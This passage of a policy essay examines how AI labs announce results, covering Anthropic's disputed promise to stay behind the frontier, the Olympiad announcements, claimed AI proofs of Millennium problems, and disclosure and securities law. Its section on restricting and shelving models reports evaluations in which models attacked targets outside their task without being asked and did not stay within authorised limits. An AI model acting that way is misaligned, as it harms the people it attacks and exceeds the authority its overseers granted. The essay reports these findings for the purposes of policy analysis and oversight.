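| It will not release models above set capability levels without strong enough safety measures | Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 | Only if Claude 3 reached a level for which the measures were missing |
| It will release only second-best models | Recollections of private talks with Amodei | Yes, if Claude 3 was the best model available |

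Anthropic's defenders reply that it never promised to stay behind. Some employees reportedly said that holding back had been a practical priority for a time but never an explicit commitment. Anthropic's written policies are also consistent with an intention to stay at the frontier. The essay says that "excessive caution" must not leave the most safety-conscious researchers with systems far behind the frontier, and the scaling policy makes release depend on safety measures, not on what competitors have released.

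The defenders also dispute that Claude 3 advanced the frontier much. On most benchmarks it did little better than the original GPT-4, which was a year old, and one defender pointed out that it did worse than the November 2023 version of GPT-4. This is a reasonable reply about the size of the advance, but it does not fully answer someone who expected Anthropic to release nothing that could be called the best.

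The published record contains no clear promise to stay behind, so the charge that Anthropic broke a written commitment fails. The private remarks are harder to dismiss, because two people with different relationships to the company reported much the same understanding, and Anthropic acted on it in 2022. Amodei may have been describing his plan at the time, which his listeners mistook for a lasting policy. He may also have been vaguer than he should have been with people whose money and support he wanted. Nobody has produced a recording or letter that would settle what he said.

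The confusion could also have arisen because two different rules both required Anthropic to keep Claude from the public until November 2022. One was to avoid starting a race, which leaves a lab free to compete once somebody else has started one. Amodei now explains the decision this way. The other was to refuse to sell the best model, and a lab following that rule has to keep holding back for as long as it builds good ones. Even an attentive observer could not tell from Anthropic's conduct which rule it was following.

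### Anthropic's publicity in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was competing openly for attention. On 5 February it released Claude Opus 4.6 a few hours after OpenAI had launched a platform for companies that use AI agents. OpenAI released a new programming model less than an hour later, according to Tech Brew (2026). The two releases were probably ready beforehand, but the timing suggests that neither company wanted the other to dominate the day's news. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, people bet that OpenAI will soon follow, and vice versa.

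That same week, Anthropic spent millions of dollars on its first Super Bowl advertisements, Fortune (2026) reports. The ads mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Altman called them deceptive. They promoted a business model and not a new capability, so they did not break the 2023 policy, but they show how much less Anthropic now worried about drawing attention to itself.

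Anthropic's claims about AI that helps to build AI are closer to what Karnofsky had in mind. Tech Brew notes that OpenAI emphasised that its new programming model had "basically coded itself", and that Anthropic had bragged of something similar weeks earlier about its product Cowork. Investors and rivals can take such a claim as a sign that progress may soon speed up. Daniel Kokotajlo also wants labs to report this kind of development, so Anthropic would not serve his purpose by keeping quiet about it. Outsiders would learn more from a published measurement of how much of the work the model did, and how much people had to correct, than from a boast at a launch.

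Anthropic still holds models back, but it now announces this at the time, as it did with Mythos Preview in April. Its quiet decision in 2022 earned it trust, whereas an industry insider in the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) dismissed the 2026 warnings as hype meant to help Anthropic corner the market. But banks and software companies could act on the Mythos announcement. In the autumn of 2022, legislators and teachers could not prepare for a chatbot they had never heard of, though rumours about it had reached Anthropic's main competitor.

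## Rules for when and how to announce results

A lab can limit publicity without keeping a result secret, for instance by waiting until an agreed date to announce it or by letting outsiders check it first. In July 2025, the organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, tried to get AI companies to do both.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

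The organisers of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) coordinated officially with AI companies for the first time. The companies tested their models on the same six problems as the 630 students. IMO judges certified the companies' results and asked them to publish on 28 July, according to a Reuters story carried by GDN Online. The closing ceremony was on 19 July, so waiting until then would have given the students more than a week of attention to themselves.

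OpenAI had not officially entered the 2025 International Math Olympiad, but on the day of the ceremony its researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard. A volunteer who graded students' work recalls in *IMO 2025* (2025) that an AI company announced its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals. Google DeepMind announced the same score the following Monday, when the organisers allowed the cooperating companies to publish early. Harmonic, a smaller AI company, still planned to wait until 28 July, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*.

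Both models solved five problems and failed the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42. That was the minimum for gold, so it mattered who marked the answers. IMO coordinators marked DeepMind's. OpenAI relied on three former medallists, who could not use the official marking schemes because these are not public. Joseph Myers had pointed this out on 28 June, before the contest began, in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), adding that developers who wanted a proper independent assessment should already have been talking to the organisers.

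Even official marking established only that the answers were right. The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* reports that Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used and whether humans had helped. Google had given its model a collection of good solutions and some hints on approaching IMO problems, while OpenAI said it had not optimised its model for the contest. Readers cannot tell such differences from the scores. The volunteer grader called any claim of being "officially graded" a misrepresentation at best, because consulting a few coordinators is different from submitting work through channels that all the contest's officials endorse. That is hard to reconcile with Reuters' report that IMO judges certified the results.

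The companies also disagreed about what the organisers had asked. Harmonic said the IMO Board had made the request to it and "the other leading AI companies that participated". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the request covered "all AI labs". OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that his company had spoken to one board member, who asked it to wait until after the award ceremony, and that nobody had requested a longer delay. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, also quotes Brown's explanation of why OpenAI had not entered. The IMO had emailed OpenAI about a contest in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and Brown said nobody had offered it a contest in ordinary language.

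These accounts are largely compatible. If the organisers sent the 28 July request only to participating companies, OpenAI may never have received it. But OpenAI knew that the organisers did not want AI to overshadow the students, and it announced its result at the earliest moment that met the request it had received. The volunteer says that afterwards, employees of another AI company brought laptops to the celebratory dinner and asked graders to mark their model's solutions on the spot, and press coverage turned to the AI results.

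The public would have lost very little by waiting nine days for the news. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. OpenAI also said it would not release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months, so nobody urgently needed the news to prepare.

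In 2026 companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam. They had to answer within a time limit without human help, and they sent their solutions to the organisers for grading. Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on 22 July, the day after the contest ended, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The investor Deedy Das then said he had given the questions to four other models himself and all had scored full marks. Official grading makes a claim more credible, but it can't stop people from testing models themselves and publishing the scores.

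### The mathematics announcements of 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blowup. OpenAI's proof describes a blowup.

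International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* gives the company's account. OpenAI began on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which also describe fluid flow. About 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, and another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean. OpenAI finished on 6 September and offered the two researchers a joint announcement, but learned that they had solved a different problem. Rivals' unannounced work seems to have been enough to start a race, as with the rumours about Claude in 2022.

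OpenAI presented its Navier–Stokes result on a call with reporters. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, contrasted this with Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had published proofs that a computer could check. But OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), dated the same day, links to a paper and the Lean code, so any gap between the call and publication was probably a matter of hours, though it still affected the first news stories. OpenAI had finished its proof two days earlier and could easily have published it before the call.

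The Lean check gave mathematicians good reason to take the claim seriously. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) said the proof, if it held up, would be by far the most important an AI model had produced. On 11 September the Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised a "deliberately unhurried" review. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

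A computer can confirm that each step in a Lean proof follows from the last, but people still have to check that the code states the right problem and matches the written argument. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that OpenAI's code did not match its paper. Hansen thought the code probably still solves the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*). An outside check before the announcement might have found the mismatch.

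OpenAI's proof also relies on an outside force pushing the fluid. The official problem allows this, so the company did not overstate the result by calling it a solution. But the case without a force remained open. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed to have settled that case. They did not release a file of numerical data needed for a key step, so nobody else can yet check their proof fully.

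Checking a proof also doesn't establish whose ideas it used. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts that he and Alpöge kept in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the company said its researchers and agents had seen none of that work before its release, and that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence through Buckmaster's prompts. Outsiders cannot inspect the records behind that denial.

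OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from the same unreleased model on 6 October. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that many came with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the rest. Readers could tell from the warning which results to trust less, but 722 papers at once are a heavy burden on the few people able to judge them. At a meeting at the Royal Society later that month, mathematicians complained that labs were flooding the field with almost impenetrable papers.

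OpenAI chose outside reviewers for its next large claim but announced the result before they had finished. On 26 October it said that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The reviewers, five outside physicists, said they were satisfied on 10 November. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean code stated the right problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which remained unpublished. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* adds that the proof covers only half of the Millennium problem.

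Alpöge announced what may be the largest claim of all with far less ceremony. On 20 November he posted a four-page note on his personal website, saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and released 17 million lines of Lean code. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof the next day. Four days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* still said that nobody outside the team had reported checking the statement. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. The note made news around the world anyway, so a modest announcement does little to limit the attention a result this important receives.

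| Claim (2026) | What the claimants published | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force, 8 September | Paper and Lean code | Apparently settled, though the code and paper differ |
| 722 manuscripts, 6 October | Papers, many with Lean proofs | Mathematicians complain that labs' papers are almost impenetrable |
| First half of Yang–Mills, 26 October | Lean code, but not the written proof | Five physicists chosen by OpenAI accept it |
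| Riemann hypothesis, 20 November | Short note and Lean code | Lean specialists certify it, but nobody has read it all |
| Navier–Stokes without a force, 20 November | Paper without a necessary data file | Nobody outside the team can fully check it yet |

### Restricting, shelving and delaying

Outsiders can check a proof without using the model that wrote it, but they need to use a model to check a claim about its hacking ability. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it advertised the model as the best available in cybersecurity and other fields. The public version refused advanced cybersecurity requests, and only a small group of testers could use its full abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This restriction was sensible, but it prevented most people from testing the claim.

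Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-launch version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In a simulation, that version attacked targets outside its task, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. The Next Web reported these results on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. Buyers and legislators would have had a much better picture of Astra if they had seen these results alongside OpenAI's benchmark scores.

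On the same day, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' summary of the story. A lab that shelves a model loses sales and protects the public from the model's faults, but can still use it internally. News of the decision can also impress investors, as other warnings of danger can. The useful information for outsiders is what went wrong in the tests, and a lab could publish that without promoting the model.

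A lab can also delay its research papers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, along with stricter internal review. Former and current staff said the aim was to protect Google's lead. To outsiders, this looks the same as the restraint that Karnofsky recommended, because rivals learn of a discovery later whatever the reason for the delay. Rethink Priorities thought another group would have needed six months to find what OpenAI reported about GPT-3, so an embargo of that length could have delayed the discovery's spread by nearly as much as permanent secrecy.

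Readers can sometimes infer a lab's motive from what it withholds. A cautious lab would delay papers that help others build stronger models but promptly publish its own models' faults, while a lab protecting its business would hold back both. The Financial Times' sources said that DeepMind had blocked a paper in which Gemini compared poorly with a rival, which suggests a commercial motive. But commercial secrecy is more likely to last than restraint motivated by caution, because the lab profits from it.

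### What labs have promised about publicity

No major lab's published policy appears to contain a specific rule on publicity. The closest is Anthropic's loosely worded 2023 aim to be thoughtful about demonstrations. The labs' safety frameworks set conditions for developing and releasing dangerous models but say little about when or how to announce them. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says it expects safety concerns to reduce what it publishes, but the charter sets no criteria for announcements.

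Joint promises also lack rules on publicity. Under the White House commitments of 2023, companies promised to report the capabilities and limits of important new models at release, which is a rule about disclosure. The Associated Press's account of the September 2026 White House accord mentions internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no rule on publicity. Labs have not always settled how to report their failures, either. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios in September that the company did not yet have a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, although he wanted one.

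A lab could start without waiting for the others. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs publish who makes each important decision, whether anyone challenged it beforehand and how many decisions changed as a result. Only a supervisor would receive the challengers' names, so that junior staff could object without being penalised. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the first lab to do this would lose little, because it would reveal how it governs itself and not what its models can do. Their proposal is meant for decisions such as training and release, but a lab could publish the same record for announcements. Outsiders could then check the work of an internal review board, which Karnofsky suggests. If the board had reviewed fifty announcements and changed none, outsiders would have reason to doubt that its reviews had any effect.

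### What the law requires labs to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to describe the models' abilities and limits to businesses that build on them, and to publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach a set amount of training computation. That can happen well before launch, so the Commission may know of a model before the public does.

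California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and any role outside evaluators played. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

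California also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Legislators presumably wanted to prevent false reassurance, but the wording could also cover a lab that knowingly exaggerates a danger to attract attention. A sincere forecast such as Hubinger's would almost certainly be allowed.

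These laws mostly apply to releases and incidents. OpenAI had not released its Navier–Stokes model, so California's law did not require a public report on it before or after the press call. A lab can therefore publicly announce its most powerful system while being required to disclose less about it than about an ordinary product.

### Publicity before a share listing

American securities law comes closest to a rule on publicity itself. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company may not offer shares to the public until it has filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC interprets "offer" to include publicity that stirs up investors' interest, even if it doesn't mention shares. The confidential drafts that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in June 2026 do not count as filings, so both companies were still subject to this limit. After the public filing,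 written offers must still follow the SEC's rules for a prospectus, the document that sets out a company's finances and risks.

Companies have had trouble with these rules. In 2004, Salesforce postponed its listing after The New York Times profiled its chief executive, and Google had to add the text of a Playboy interview with its founders to its filing. If a company breaks the rules, buyers may also be able to demand their money back.

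But the law still allows ordinary announcements. The SEC protects factual information that a company regularly releases to customers and suppliers in its usual way. This normally covers a product launch but is a poor fit for a prediction that AGI is near. The exemption gives a lab a reason to announce often before it files, since regular publicity is easier to defend than a sudden burst. Companies may also sound out large investors privately, so the limits do little to stop private demos like those that helped OpenAI secure Microsoft's investment.

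An SEC rule called Regulation FD generally forbids listed companies to give important information to selected investors without telling the public, unless the investors agree to keep it confidential. A striking private demo for investors could therefore force a public announcement. The rule does not normally stop a company from briefing a government before the public.

Daily Sabah described the June applications as a way to gauge investors' interest and prepare for a quick listing. Rosenbacke and colleagues still described Anthropic as preparing to list in October. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in late September, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg story cited by Reuters. Both companies therefore had strong reasons to impress investors while the law limited how openly they could try to do so.

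### Five possible rules

Labs could still announce results under rules that require them to let outsiders verify the results first, announce them on agreed dates, state their limits alongside them, avoid teasers, and tell governments before the public.

Verification works best when somebody other than the lab chooses the reviewers and everyone knows what they checked. The Olympiad's markers checked answers but not methods. The Yang–Mills committee checked a formal statement, without claiming to understand the whole proof. Waiting for that committee would have delayed OpenAI's announcement by 15 days. A rival might have announced something similar in that time, but an independent reviewer could protect the lab's claim to have been first by recording when each result arrived.

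An agreed announcement date removes most of the advantage of rushing, but only among labs that accept it. Google waited in 2025, and a company outside the agreement got the headlines for two days. A contest organiser or scientific journal is a natural choice to set the date, partly because competitors that arrange launch dates among themselves might draw antitrust scrutiny.

The easiest of these rules to follow is to state limits beside results. OpenAI could have put both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores in the same table, and Weil could have written that GPT-5 had found existing solutions to the Erdős problems. Stating limits would make announcements more accurate without necessarily reducing the investment they attract.

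A ban on teasers needs to define them carefully, because an early warning can look like a teaser. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach its "critical" level of danger in cybersecurity. Security teams could use that notice to prepare, which they could not do with a post hinting that something amazing was coming. A workable rule would allow announcements about unreleased models only if they contain something that outsiders can check, such as the Navier–Stokes proof, or act on, such as the Astra warning.

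Telling governments first gives officials time to prepare, but outsiders can't easily see whether a lab has done it. The news may also leak, as the plans for Astra did after Altman's demonstration in Washington.

Rules that only postpone announcements would slow AI very little. If every lab held every result for two weeks, each result would come out two weeks late, however many there were. The delays would add up only if each lab had to hear a rival's result before starting its next step, in which case ten steps would take 20 weeks longer. Some work does depend on rivals in this way, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort began with a rumour, which no rule about announcements would have delayed.

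| Rule | Would outsiders see a breach? | What the first lab to comply loses | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside verification first | Yes, if reviewers publish what they checked and when | Days or weeks, and perhaps credit for being first | Time to prepare, if the result reveals an urgent danger |
| Agreed dates | Yes, at once | Headlines to any lab that has not agreed | Usually a few days' notice |
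| Limits stated beside results | Often, once specialists examine the claim | Some of the announcement's power to impress | Almost nothing |
| No teasers | Yes, though people may dispute what counts | Early interest from investors, customers and recruits | Some early warning, unless the rule exempts useful notices |
| Governments before the public | Rarely, unless officials reveal it | Little, apart from the risk of a leak | Time to prepare, and a say in decisions made before the announcement |
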